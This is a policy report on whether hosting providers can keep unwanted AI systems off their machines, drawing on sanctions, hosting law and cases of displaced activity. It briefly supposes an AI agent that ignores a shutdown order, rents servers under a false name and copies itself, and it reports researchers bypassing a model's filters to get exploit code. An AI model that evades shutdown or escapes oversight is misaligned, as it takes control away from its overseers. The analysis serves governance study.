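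The model leaves out owners who want a host's servers for their own use, as MaxiDed's owners may have. They made about fifteen times as much from DepFile as from hosting, and Noroozian and colleagues speculate that the owners valued the hosting company mostly as a source of cheap servers for DepFile. Someone who wants to run an unwanted AI system could likewise buy or set up a small host. Such an owner would not need to earn anything from other customers, so a falling rental price would not drive the host out of business.

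### The sanctions of 2025

During 2025 the United States and its allies tried to deter providers from serving customers that others refused. On 11 February they sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host, and two of its operators for serving LockBit, a ransomware group that had extorted more than $120 million from its victims (Associated Press, 2025). The next day, Dutch police raided a building in Amsterdam and seized 127 of Zservers' machines. They found hacking tools there that belonged to LockBit and Conti, another ransomware group.

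On 1 July the U.S. Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a hosting company in St Petersburg. Its customers included the operators of Lumma and Meduza, who had used these password-stealing programs against American defence and technology companies. The sanctions froze any property Aeza had in the United States and barred Americans from doing business with it. They also covered four of its leaders, two Russian subsidiaries and a British company through which Aeza leased internet addresses to criminals. Foreign firms that deal with a sanctioned host also risk penalties, so the host can lose suppliers as well as customers.

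Aeza kept operating. Silent Push, a security firm that sells data on criminal infrastructure, detected Aeza's systems moving to a different network after the sanctions. Cyber Security News, summarising the Treasury's account, reports that Aeza tried to rebrand and created a new British company, Hypercore, to hide its connections.

In November the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, another St Petersburg host. The United States and Britain also sanctioned Hypercore, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Britain added Aeza to its own sanctions list, according to Cyprus Mail's *US, UK and Australia sanction Russian cyber firms over ransomware links* (2025). The British National Crime Agency estimates in *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* that Media Land's director, Alexander Volosovik, had by then been serving criminals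 for almost a decade. His customers included LockBit and the ransomware group Black Basta.

Rebranding, moving servers and replacing suppliers cost money. Noroozian and colleagues saw higher costs as one of the few promising ways to disrupt hosts like MaxiDed, whose profits were too small to cover them. Sanctions probably deter a respectable host even more, because it has customers to lose. But after sanctioning a host that depends on customers other providers refuse, a government can do little more to threaten that host unless police can reach its machines or owners. Dutch police could reach Zservers' machines in Amsterdam, while the owners of Media Land and Aeza were in Russia.

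MaxiDed's accounts show two years of losses, yet it kept serving criminals until the police intervened. Even a small reward may therefore be enough to keep one holdout host open.

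## What the law requires, allows and forbids

A small profit can be enough to keep a provider hosting an AI system that others refuse, but only while the law allows it. Legislators wrote most hosting law with illegal files, fraud and hostile states in mind, so a host that discovers an unwanted AI workload has to work out which rules apply. A ransomware gang breaks the law almost everywhere, but an AI agent that ignored its shutdown order and rents servers under a false name may have broken little more than the host's terms of service, at least until it harms somebody.

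### Duties in the European Union

The Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024, and it covers cloud and web hosting as well as social networks. A host is not liable for illegal information it stores for a customer if it does not know about it. Once it knows, it keeps this protection only if it quickly removes the information or blocks access. The Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor customers or search for signs of crime, but a host does not lose its protection by searching voluntarily and in good faith.

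Every host must let people report illegal content electronically. A host is treated as knowing about the content if a careful host could tell from the report, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal. If a hospital under attack sends a host in Frankfurt the internet address and the ransom note, and the host does nothing, the host probably loses its protection from liability. National law then determines whether it owes the hospital damages. A host that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must also tell the police.

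These rules fit AI workloads badly because they cover illegal information. Malicious code or stolen records on a rented server would qualify, but model weights are rarely illegal in themselves. The Frankfurt host might have no legal reason to act against an escaped agent that has not yet attacked anyone.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places its duties on those who develop, import, sell or use AI systems. The developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A firm that only rents out machines has none of these duties, but a cloud company that markets a model under its own name counts as a provider. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can require the provider of a dangerous general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Such an order does not remove copies that have left the provider's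 control, and whether hosts agree to run them matters most for those copies.

Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, requires cloud and data-centre companies to manage the security of their own systems, which is relevant to the risk that an intruder takes over the machines. It generally exempts firms with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual sales, so some of the small hosts that worry Sutskever would fall outside it.

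### Freedom to refuse in the United States

An American host may drop a customer for almost any reason its contract allows. In January 2021 Amazon Web Services (AWS) suspended Parler, a social network whose users had called for violence around the attack on the US Capitol. Parler sued, but a federal judge in Seattle declined to order AWS to restore service, because the contract let AWS suspend a customer immediately for breaking its terms.

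American law puts less pressure on a host to drop a customer. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by the Islamic State tried to hold Twitter, Google and Facebook liable for letting the group use their services. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It found no general duty for communication services to cut off customers after learning that they use the service illegally, though a company that consciously takes part in a crime is still liable. The hospital's letter would therefore probably carry more legal weight in Frankfurt than in Virginia.

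Chavez (2026) explains in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that American hosts must refuse service to customers under sanctions. But the Treasury first has to identify the customer, and it has little to list when an agent changes its name every month.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. The companies would have had to record names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses, and to report any foreign customer whose training run might produce a large model useful for cyberattacks. The department could also have told them to close or restrict the accounts of particular people or countries, which would have replaced many hosts' separate decisions with a single one.

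The department took comments until the end of April 2024 but had not adopted a final rule when the Biden administration left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the executive order that was the basis for the reporting of training runs, but not his own order of January 2021, which was the basis for the identity check. The November 2026 export rule on remote access to chips partly overlaps with the proposal but has a different legal basis.

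California came closer to regulating hosts directly. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to ask for the identity and purpose of any customer renting enough computing to train one of the most powerful models. Operators would also have had to be able to promptly shut down all the machines such a customer was using to train or run models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Like Egan and Heim's proposal, it would not have covered a gang that only runs copies of a finished model.

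### Identity rules in China, India and the Gulf

China already requires the identity check that the United States only proposed. Its law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, requires companies to obtain the real identity of customers for cloud services, server hosting and the rental of server space, and forbids them to serve customers who withhold it. Companies must also recheck accounts that look fraudulent. Under the Cybersecurity Law, they must stop the spread of banned information they discover, keep a record and report it to the authorities.

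Since August 2023 China has had separate rules for generative AI services, such as chatbots. A company that offers the Chinese public a service that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The rules exempt organisations that develop or use such systems without offering them to the public in mainland China. A foreign customer who rents chips in Shanghai and runs copies of an AI system only for use abroad would face the identity check but probably not the filing. China's list of banned information also includes political speech that is lawful elsewhere, so a host there may have to refuse customers whom most other hosts would accept.

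India went further in one respect. In April 2022 its national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, directed data centres, cloud companies and firms that rent virtual servers to record each customer's verified name and address, ownership and purpose in hiring the service. They must keep the records for at least five years after the customer leaves. The rule resembles the full check that Egan and Heim wanted only for the largest customers, but it does not tell hosts which purposes to refuse.

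Hosts can also acquire duties through agreements, as in the United Arab Emirates. Chavez describes a 2024 agreement between Microsoft and the Emirati AI company G42, and a later partnership between the two governments with security standards, audits and joint oversight. The terms mostly protect American technology from diversion to others. In return, the Trump administration has promised the Emirates continued access to American chips for as long as they keep to the terms. Such an agreement can bind hosts that the American government could not regulate by statute, but each new country has to be persuaded separately.

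| Place of the host | Must it identify every customer? | Must it look for illegal use? | Must it act once it knows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | No | No general duty, and governments may not impose one | Yes, or it loses its protection from liability |
| United States | No; proposed in 2024 for foreign customers | No general duty | Usually not, except under sanctions or where it would be taking part in a crime |
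| China | Yes | Yes, for fraud and banned information | Yes, and it must report |
| India | Yes, including the purpose | No general duty | Usually after a court or government order |

More than one row can apply to the same machine. Richardson and colleagues point out that governments claim authority over what happens on their territory and over their own companies abroad. In their data on projects outside the United States, domestic operators accounted for 11% of the value. American companies were the only identified operators, by value, in 26 countries, and Chinese companies in eight. A host in such a country may receive different instructions from the government where its machines are located and the government where it has its headquarters.

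### Legal obstacles to a joint refusal

A host that turns a customer away on its own rarely has trouble with competition law. In a 1919 case about Colgate, the US Supreme Court recognised that a company with no aim of creating a monopoly may choose whom it deals with. Competitors that agree to refuse customers face greater legal risk. In 1941 the Court ruled against a guild of dress designers whose members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The guild argued that it was only fighting piracy, but the Court held that the designers could not join together to police copying themselves, even if copying were unlawful in every state.

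American courts have been more flexible since a 1985 case about a buying group for stationers. They now condemn joint refusals to deal automatically mainly where the firms have market power or control something a competitor needs. Otherwise they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. European law also forbids agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those whose benefits reach consumers and that go no further than necessary.

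An agreement not to serve a known ransomware gang would probably survive this weighing, since the gang does not compete with anyone in a lawful market. An agreement to refuse a small AI company would be riskier, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell AI as well as computing and might gain if the company disappeared. The riskiest agreement would be the remedy that worked so well in the laboratory, where careful players shut out careless ones. If large cloud companies agreed to deny a careless neocloud the chips or network connections it needs, they would be boycotting a competitor. Even a good safety reason might not make the boycott lawful, just as the dress designers' reason did not justify theirs.

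Hosts can reduce their antitrust risk by sharing facts but deciding separately which AI systems to run. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaching antitrust law. Congress let the act lapse for six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and then revived it only for a short term. The act would cover sharing a ransomware gang's internet addresses, but it less clearly covers a warning about an AI system that copies itself and has attacked nobody. A government order avoids the antitrust problem because each host can comply without an agreement with its rivals.

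Some countries forbid their companies to obey certain orders from abroad. A 1996 EU regulation, known as the blocking statute, forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions laws, chiefly on Cuba and Iran. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland cancelled the telephone and internet contracts of the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli Iran, which was under American sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company may normally cancel a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that the company was obeying the American laws covered by the statute, it must prove that it had another reason. If it can't, a court can annul the cancellation unless that would cause the company disproportionate losses.

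The European statute covers only the foreign laws listed in its annex, so it would not protect an AI workload unless the EU extended the annex. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 is broader. It forbids organisations to help carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens or companies, and the victims can sue. A host with business in both the United States and China might face a US penalty for serving a blacklisted Chinese customer and a Chinese lawsuit for refusing to. A blacklist limited to criminals whom both countries want to stop would avoid this conflict, and a list drawn up jointly might too.

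Under the Digital Services Act, a host that suspends a customer over illegal content or a breach of its terms must usually explain its decision, including the facts it relied on and the ways to challenge it. This protects harmless firms flagged by mistake, but it also shows harmful ones what to change before they apply to another host. The duty covers only existing customers, so a host can reject a new applicant without explaining why.

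Since September 2025, Europe's Data Act has also required cloud companies to let customers switch to a competitor with no more than two months' notice. The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) welcomes the Data Act for freeing customers from dependence on one company and letting them combine several. A customer who expects its host to refuse to run an AI system can use the same rights to have a second host ready.

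### The order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the United States government made an AI model unavailable in every country at once, without having to persuade any host to refuse it. Anthropic, an American AI company, had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters against requests that could help with cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

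The trouble began with Amazon, one of those partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers got past the filters, and Fable 5 identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it. Amazon also sells Anthropic's models through AWS, so a gatekeeper had raised the alarm about a product it was hosting.

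A Commerce Department letter that Anthropic received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, whether they were in the United States or abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. LBC (2026) reported that it asked AWS to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Anthropic's older models stayed available. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

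Anthropic obeyed but objected that the bypass was narrow and that the same standard, applied to everybody, would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided that a law sets out a fair and transparent procedure. In later tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others can check it.

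The legal basis was also in doubt. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

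The larger question was whether using a model over the internet counts as receiving an export. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". Users of Fable 5 send requests and get answers but never see its weights or source code. The department had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and under a 2016 rule, potential access to a technology is not a release.

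The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to enormous numbers of questions. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak because the same regulations don't count giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a patient engineer could partly reconstruct the source code from it. Sanctions law covers some cloud services but exempts informational materials, and one company has invoked that exemption in a lawsuit filed on 23 June. If remote use is not an export, export law gives Washington much less power over whom hosts may serve.

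The order did not last long enough for a court to settle the question. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5 but kept the one on Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The exemption let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The department lifted both restrictions on 30 June, eighteen days after the order.

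Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests. It also promised the government early access to its most capable models, quick warnings about misuse, and staff and computing for joint research. DW reports that Lutnick, in a letter seen by Reuters, tied the decision to such commitments.

The episode shows that the weakest-link problem can be avoided when one company controls access to a model. Anthropic had kept the weights to itself, and the cloud companies sold access with its permission, so its decision was enough. Had Anthropic published the weights, the letter would have had little effect on copies already running elsewhere. Anthropic also could not have withdrawn Kimi K2.7, and closing accounts would not have switched off a system that had copied itself to rented servers.

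A mistake by a single decision-maker also affects users everywhere. If the department overrated the danger, as Anthropic believes, hundreds of millions of people lost a useful product, and no other country or host could keep it running for them. Boudry and Friederich's claim that humans control the reproduction of AI looks strong in this case, though only a few officials in one capital had that control.

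As a result of the restoration, Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score bypasses of a model's safeguards. The draft method rates each bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. A common score could help hosts reach the same judgement about a model while still deciding separately, which is safer under competition law than deciding jointly. The method is voluntary and does not help hosts identify customers.

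### Why others want hosts beyond American reach

Nine days before the order, the European Commission presented a package of laws on technological sovereignty. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, wanted to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. The order then gave her an example for her argument that, according to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, no policy paper could have supplied.

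Chavez separates two American powers that Europeans tend to confuse. The "kill switch" is the power to cut off a service through sanctions or export controls, and the "long arm" is the power to force a company to hand over data it holds abroad. In one kill-switch case, the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and he reportedly lost his Microsoft-hosted email. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had disconnected him, but later corrected this testimony. Reporters had found that the company warned the court to cut him off or lose all service. In February 2026 the Treasury only proposed to exclude the Swiss bank MBaer from the American financial system. The next day the bank dropped its appeal against the loss of its Swiss licence and went into liquidation.

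American cloud companies have tried to reassure their customers. AWS has a separate European cloud run by EU residents. Microsoft has promised to contest orders to suspend its European operations, and it keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if Microsoft had to stop operating there. Google offers a version of its cloud that can run with no outside connection. Chavez thinks such measures can delay a cutoff and make it harder to hide, but that no contract can override a sanctions order.

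The Commission has responded by proposing the Cloud and AI Development Act. The proposal is based on the finding that three non-European hyperscalers hold over 70% of the European cloud market, while EU companies' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. It would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels", which Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* describes as follows.

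| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The infrastructure is in the EU |
| 2 | The service has demonstrated its independence from non-EU countries |
| 3 | The service also meets tests of EU ownership, control and staffing |
| 4 | The whole supply chain is transparent and under control, with no interference from a non-EU country |

Member states would assess which level each public service needs, and public bodies would buy accordingly. An American hyperscaler with a data centre in Ireland could easily reach the first level. Chavez expects the middle levels to exclude American companies because of the US government's powers over them, although the Commission could still certify some non-European companies. The Act also aims to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

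None of this is law yet. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing last updated on 18 November, lists it as legislation in progress and notes that companies, mostly non-European ones, consider it discriminatory. Earlier that month, the two members leading Parliament's work on it presented a draft report, which is not Parliament's final position, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). They want common European standards and accredited auditors, so that companies can't choose the country where a label is easiest to get. According to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, they would also require private operators in critical sectors such as energy to assess which of their activities need the higher levels.

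The proposal concerns who can interrupt a service and was not designed to keep unwanted AI systems off European machines. A fully independent European host could keep a hospital's software running when the US government wanted it stopped, but it could also ignore a justified American request to cut off a dangerous system. Each such host adds another provider that has to make the right decision itself. It would still be subject to the Digital Services Act and to European courts, which makes it a very different holdout from Aeza or Media Land.

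Services may also be less independent than their levels suggest. A European-owned service can still run on American chips, software and models, and Chavez argues that the United States keeps its kill switch over those inputs wherever they are used. He proposes that Washington limit its own power. It could cut off an ally only for listed reasons, such as evading sanctions or stealing model weights, and would normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem. It would have to justify any restriction on a whole model and choose the narrowest restriction that works.

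After the June order, some G7 governments reportedly discussed a channel that would restore access for vetted allies. Governments that trust the process behind an American refusal have less reason to build hosts that can defy it. Chavez warns that governments that don't trust the process may turn to Chinese suppliers. Their hosts would then answer to the Chinese government's idea of which workloads are unwanted.

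## Cases in which refused activity moved elsewhere

When a host or country refuses an activity, the people behind it may give it up, continue in secret, or take it to another host or country that still accepts it. This last response is called displacement. If displacement were always quick and complete, refusals would achieve nothing while even one host or country still accepted the activity. Nobody has measured displacement for AI systems that hosts turned away, but researchers have measured it for Bitcoin mining, spam, an online forum and hidden bank deposits. There are also some figures for AI services that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Researchers can only follow an activity that survives somewhere, so these cases are not a random sample.

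### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is the refused activity most like an AI workload, because it fills large halls with specialised computers. The machines race to guess the answer to a puzzle, and the winner of each race earns newly issued bitcoins. The industry measures the machines' combined speed, the hashrate, in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

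China did 75.5% of the world's Bitcoin mining in September 2019, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021), an update from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Its share had fallen to roughly half of that by June 2021, when the Chinese government banned mining. The world's hashrate, the total computing power used for mining, dropped by 38% that month, about as much as China had been contributing, so Chinese miners seem to have shut down together. In July and August, the mining pools (groups of miners who share their rewards) that supply Cambridge with data reported no activity in China.

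The Bitcoin network recovered from China's 2021 mining ban within six months. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the hashrate fell to a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June and was back at 194 EH/s on 21 December, close to its level before the ban. In February 2022 it set a record of 248 EH/s. The United States gained most, rising from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 71 EH/s in January 2022, though American mining had been growing faster than the rest of the network before the ban. Bitcoin issues a roughly fixed number of coins a day, so while the Chinese machines were off, miners elsewhere earned more per machine and had a reason to expand.

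Many miners leaving China went to Kazakhstan, whose share of global Bitcoin mining rose from 8.2% in April 2021 to 18.1% in August. Power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown then forced miners there to suspend work. The government also raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners. By mid-2026 Kazakhstan had dropped out of the ten largest mining countries, according to *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026). A country that accepts refused activity can later lack the capacity for it or become less willing to host it.

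Mining also came back to China. The table combines the Cambridge figures for 2021 and 2022 with later estimates from Philpot and from Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025). Luxor, which sells services to miners, published both later estimates. The hashrates in the first and fourth rows are the shares multiplied by the world total.

| Date | China's share of world hashrate | China's hashrate |
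|---|---|---|
| Just before the ban | about 38% | about 74 EH/s |
| July and August 2021 | 0% reported | 0 reported |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 EH/s |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 40 EH/s |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | 145 EH/s |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | 115 EH/s |

Chinese miners could hardly have rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity in one month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks that many of them had kept mining covertly, using foreign internet addresses to hide their location until they felt safer. The figure of zero for July and August therefore overstates what the ban achieved. The 38% fall in the world total is better evidence of the ban's effect, because it does not depend on where miners claim to be. Underground miners avoid detection by using electricity from outside the public grid and scattering small groups of machines over many sites.

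China ranks third in the world in mining five years after its government, which has extensive police powers, banned it. The country's hashrate is higher than before the ban, partly because each machine is faster, though Philpot reports that enforcement in Xinjiang, in the far west, was still shrinking the underground industry in 2026. In Venezuela, which reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026, the hashrate rose by about a fifth in a single quarter. The state does most of the mining there and enforces the ban against private miners.

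The Chinese case is a limited guide to AI. Other governments had never agreed that mining was unwanted, so the ban shows only what happened when one country refused alone. Chinese miners also owned their machines, and those who left had to ship them and find buildings and electricity. A refused AI customer who rents would only have to move a file of weights, and could restart within hours if another host had idle chips. Chinese AI companies already rent chips abroad that they cannot import. Spreading machines over many sites, as the miners did, would work better for running copies of a finished model than for training a new one.

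### A host that lost its connections

Spam, unlike Bitcoin mining, is unwelcome almost everywhere. In 2008 McColo, a hosting firm in San Jose, California, hosted the control servers of several botnets, networks of hijacked computers that send spam on command. These botnets sent more than 75% of the world's spam. According to Virus Bulletin's *Disconnection of dubious provider sees spam levels plummet* (2008), Brian Krebs, a journalist at the *Washington Post*, collected evidence against McColo for months and took it to the two main companies that connected the firm to the internet. They cut McColo off on 11 November.

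Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam sources, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60%. Other firms reported falls of 5% to 90%, and Spamhaus thinks the low figures came from places that counted only the spam left after filtering. McColo regained a connection through another network, Telia, the following weekend, and the botnets started sending again. Telia ended the connection after a few hours.

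After the web hosting firm McColo was shut down, an expert quoted in Schneier's *Most Spam Came from a Single Web Hosting Firm* expected spam to return to normal in about a week, but it took much longer. Volumes doubled from their low point within two weeks (Prince, *Spam Levels Creep Back Up 2 Weeks After McColo Shutdown*, 2008), but a later count by the security firm Marshal8e6 was still only 40% of September's level (eWeek, *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback*). The German email company eleven reported a full recovery in the first week of February 2009 (Dark Reading, *Eleven*, 2009), while Google saw one only in the second half of March (Hines, *Google*, 2009).

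If spam fell by 60% and then recovered steadily over eighteen weeks, the shutdown prevented about five weeks' worth of spam (half of 0.6 × 18). It could not prevent more because the hijacked computers were still infected, and their operators only had to set up new control servers at another host.

Richard Clayton, a security researcher at Cambridge, examined the incoming mail of a medium-sized internet provider and found that much of the vanished spam had been easy to block. *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, on Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that for some customers the provider had on some days discarded 900,000 emails because the addresses did not exist. After the shutdown, the number was about 50,000 a day. Spam from blacklisted senders also fell by a larger proportion than spam overall. Virus Bulletin's summary of his work, *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients*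 (2009), adds that some filtering methods became less effective afterwards. People with good filters would therefore have noticed an improvement smaller than 60%. In Lo and Zhao's model, a penalty also falls hardest on the types that are easiest to recognise.

*Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that, while the cut-off lasted, spam fell in 87% of the regions that sent it, even though only two companies in one country had acted.

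### A forum that many firms dropped

Kiwi Farms is an online forum associated with harassment campaigns against feminists and against transgender, disabled and autistic people, some of whom killed themselves. Hundreds of firms that rent out virtual servers banned it between 2014 and 2019, and payment companies dropped it in 2016. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) found that these refusals had no overall effect on the forum's activity. The paper also tracked a later, much larger effort to remove the forum.

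In August 2022 a member of an online forum falsely told police in London, Ontario, that a Canadian transgender activist had committed murders, and armed officers went to her home. She started a campaign to make Cloudflare drop the forum. Cloudflare protects websites from floods of junk traffic that can knock them offline. Anyone can buy such an attack for as little as $10, so a hated forum can't easily stay online without protection. The company first said it would rather act on a court order than on popular opinion. On 3 September, twelve days after the campaign began, it dropped the forum, citing an immediate threat to human life.

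The forum moved to DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor, which dropped it two days later. DiamWall, another protection firm, dropped it on 15 September, and the forum was offline from 19 to 26 September. In October several of the world's roughly fifteen large networks that carry traffic between internet providers, including Lumen and Zayo, blocked routes to it, and it was offline for another week. It came back online on 30 October and stayed up apart from short interruptions.

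Vu and colleagues had copied 10.1 million public posts from Kiwi Farms over several years. They added 525,000 messages from the forum's Telegram channels and estimates of web traffic. Cloudflare's decision at first raised visits by about half, because the publicity attracted curious people. Discussion moved to Telegram when the forum was down and returned when it reopened. Activity on the main rival forum, Lolcow Farm, did not change significantly. By the end of 2022, posts, active users and traffic on Kiwi Farms had fallen by about half.

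| Group | Members before | Share still active afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Core members, who wrote 80% of posts | 5,159 | 49% |
| Casual members | 52,430 | 13% |

Most of the decline came from people leaving, since those who stayed posted almost as often as before. About 1,500 newcomers joined. During the first two weeks, automatic scoring rated their posts 2 to 2.5 times as toxic as before the disruption, well above the posts of existing members.

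The campaigners posted nearly 900 tweets on 25 August but almost none a few weeks later, and few people noticed when the forum returned. Meanwhile, its owner worked to restore it. He set up his own hosting company, wrote his own protection software and found new networks to carry his traffic. Vu and colleagues conclude that a series of court orders against individual providers would probably fail too, unless the authorities could also stop the people who maintain the site, for example by arresting them. After the study period, the forum faced more attacks, at one point regained its earlier level of activity, and moved mainly to the dark web in mid-2023.

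One later refusal failed because the forum had so few alternatives. Harica, a Greek body, is one of only two that issue security certificates for sites on the dark web. In May 2023 it announced that it would revoke the forum's certificates because of the suicides. Its support staff received threats, along with one polite message about how few alternatives the forum had. Harica postponed the decision the next day to wait for the police. One of the last available providers may hesitate to refuse even when it has no money to gain from continuing, because its refusal has a much larger effect than the first firm's.

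The campaign did not close the forum, but it halved activity there, which may have spared some victims. Vu and colleagues could not check this because they had no data on harassment outside the forum. A ransomware gang would not be weakened in the same way, because it has no casual visitors who give up when the address changes. The forum's owner could host it himself because a forum, unlike a large AI system, needs little computing.

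### Deposits in tax havens

During the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, the G20, a group of large economies, pressed tax havens to sign treaties to share bank information with other governments. Each treaty covered one pair of countries, so a French tax evader with money in Switzerland could move it to a haven that had no treaty with France.

After France and Switzerland amended their tax treaty in August 2009, one of France's richest people considered moving undeclared money from Switzerland to another country. According to the Financial Transparency Coalition's *The End Of Banking Secrecy?* (2012), somebody taped her and her wealth manager in the following months discussing $160 million in two undeclared Swiss accounts. The manager thought it too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or bring it home, and he suggested Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay.

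Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, found from data on bank deposits in havens that tax evaders shifted deposits to havens without a treaty with their home country instead of bringing the money home. By this measure, the treaties moved hidden money but did not reduce it. The havens that had signed the fewest treaties gained most, which fits Elsayyad and Konrad's prediction about the last havens to hold out.

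In a working-paper version of the study, however, Johannesen and Zucman report that most evaders did not respond to the treaties, a minority transferred deposits, and the total relocation was modest. The amended French treaty required Switzerland to answer requests for information, but French tax officials first had to know whom to ask about, which may be why most customers stayed. A host that promised to evict unwanted customers only when another country named them would give them a similar reason to stay.

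### A test of a rule that gatekeepers share

Measures of displacement show where customers went but not how many gatekeepers they had to try first. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman measured that directly by posing as customers for shell companies, which have no real business and can hide who owns money. An international rule requires firms that sell shell companies to identify the real owner, much as a know-your-customer check identifies a computing host's customer.

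*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares two rounds of the experiment. The researchers sent 7,146 emails from invented consultants in the first round, around 2010 and 2011, to almost 3,800 firms in more than 170 countries and territories. Each email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. Ten years later they sent about 5,400 more. The two sets of firms differ, so small changes between the rounds mean little.

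| Answer | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified identity documents | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for uncertified documents | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no documents | 8.7% | 10% |

Among the firms that replied in the first round, 22% asked for no identification. A customer had to approach about eleven firms on average to find one of these, and about ten in the second round, although governments had tightened the rules considerably between the two. Some governments now keep public registers of company owners without requiring proof of the information. Britain's register, for example, lists a Mr Jesus Christ as living in "Heaven".

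The measured error rate *e* was 8.7%. At that rate, ten firms deciding independently would all turn the customer away 40% of the time, and fifty firms about 1% of the time. Counting silence as refusal lowers the measured rate. But the rate may also be too high, because an offer by email is not a finished sale and some firms might have asked for documents later. Firms that sell shell companies for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars also have less reason to check a stranger than a host renting out H100s does.

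In the first round, customers needed about 10 approaches to succeed in the rich countries of the OECD, which had helped to write the rule, compared with 12 in developing countries and more than 25 in offshore financial centres. Most American firms ignored the emails, but more than 40% of those that answered asked for no documents. Findley and colleagues think that years of pressure on the offshore centres probably explain their better record. Behaviour tended to be better in countries with stricter laws, but the laws explained only about a sixth of the variation.

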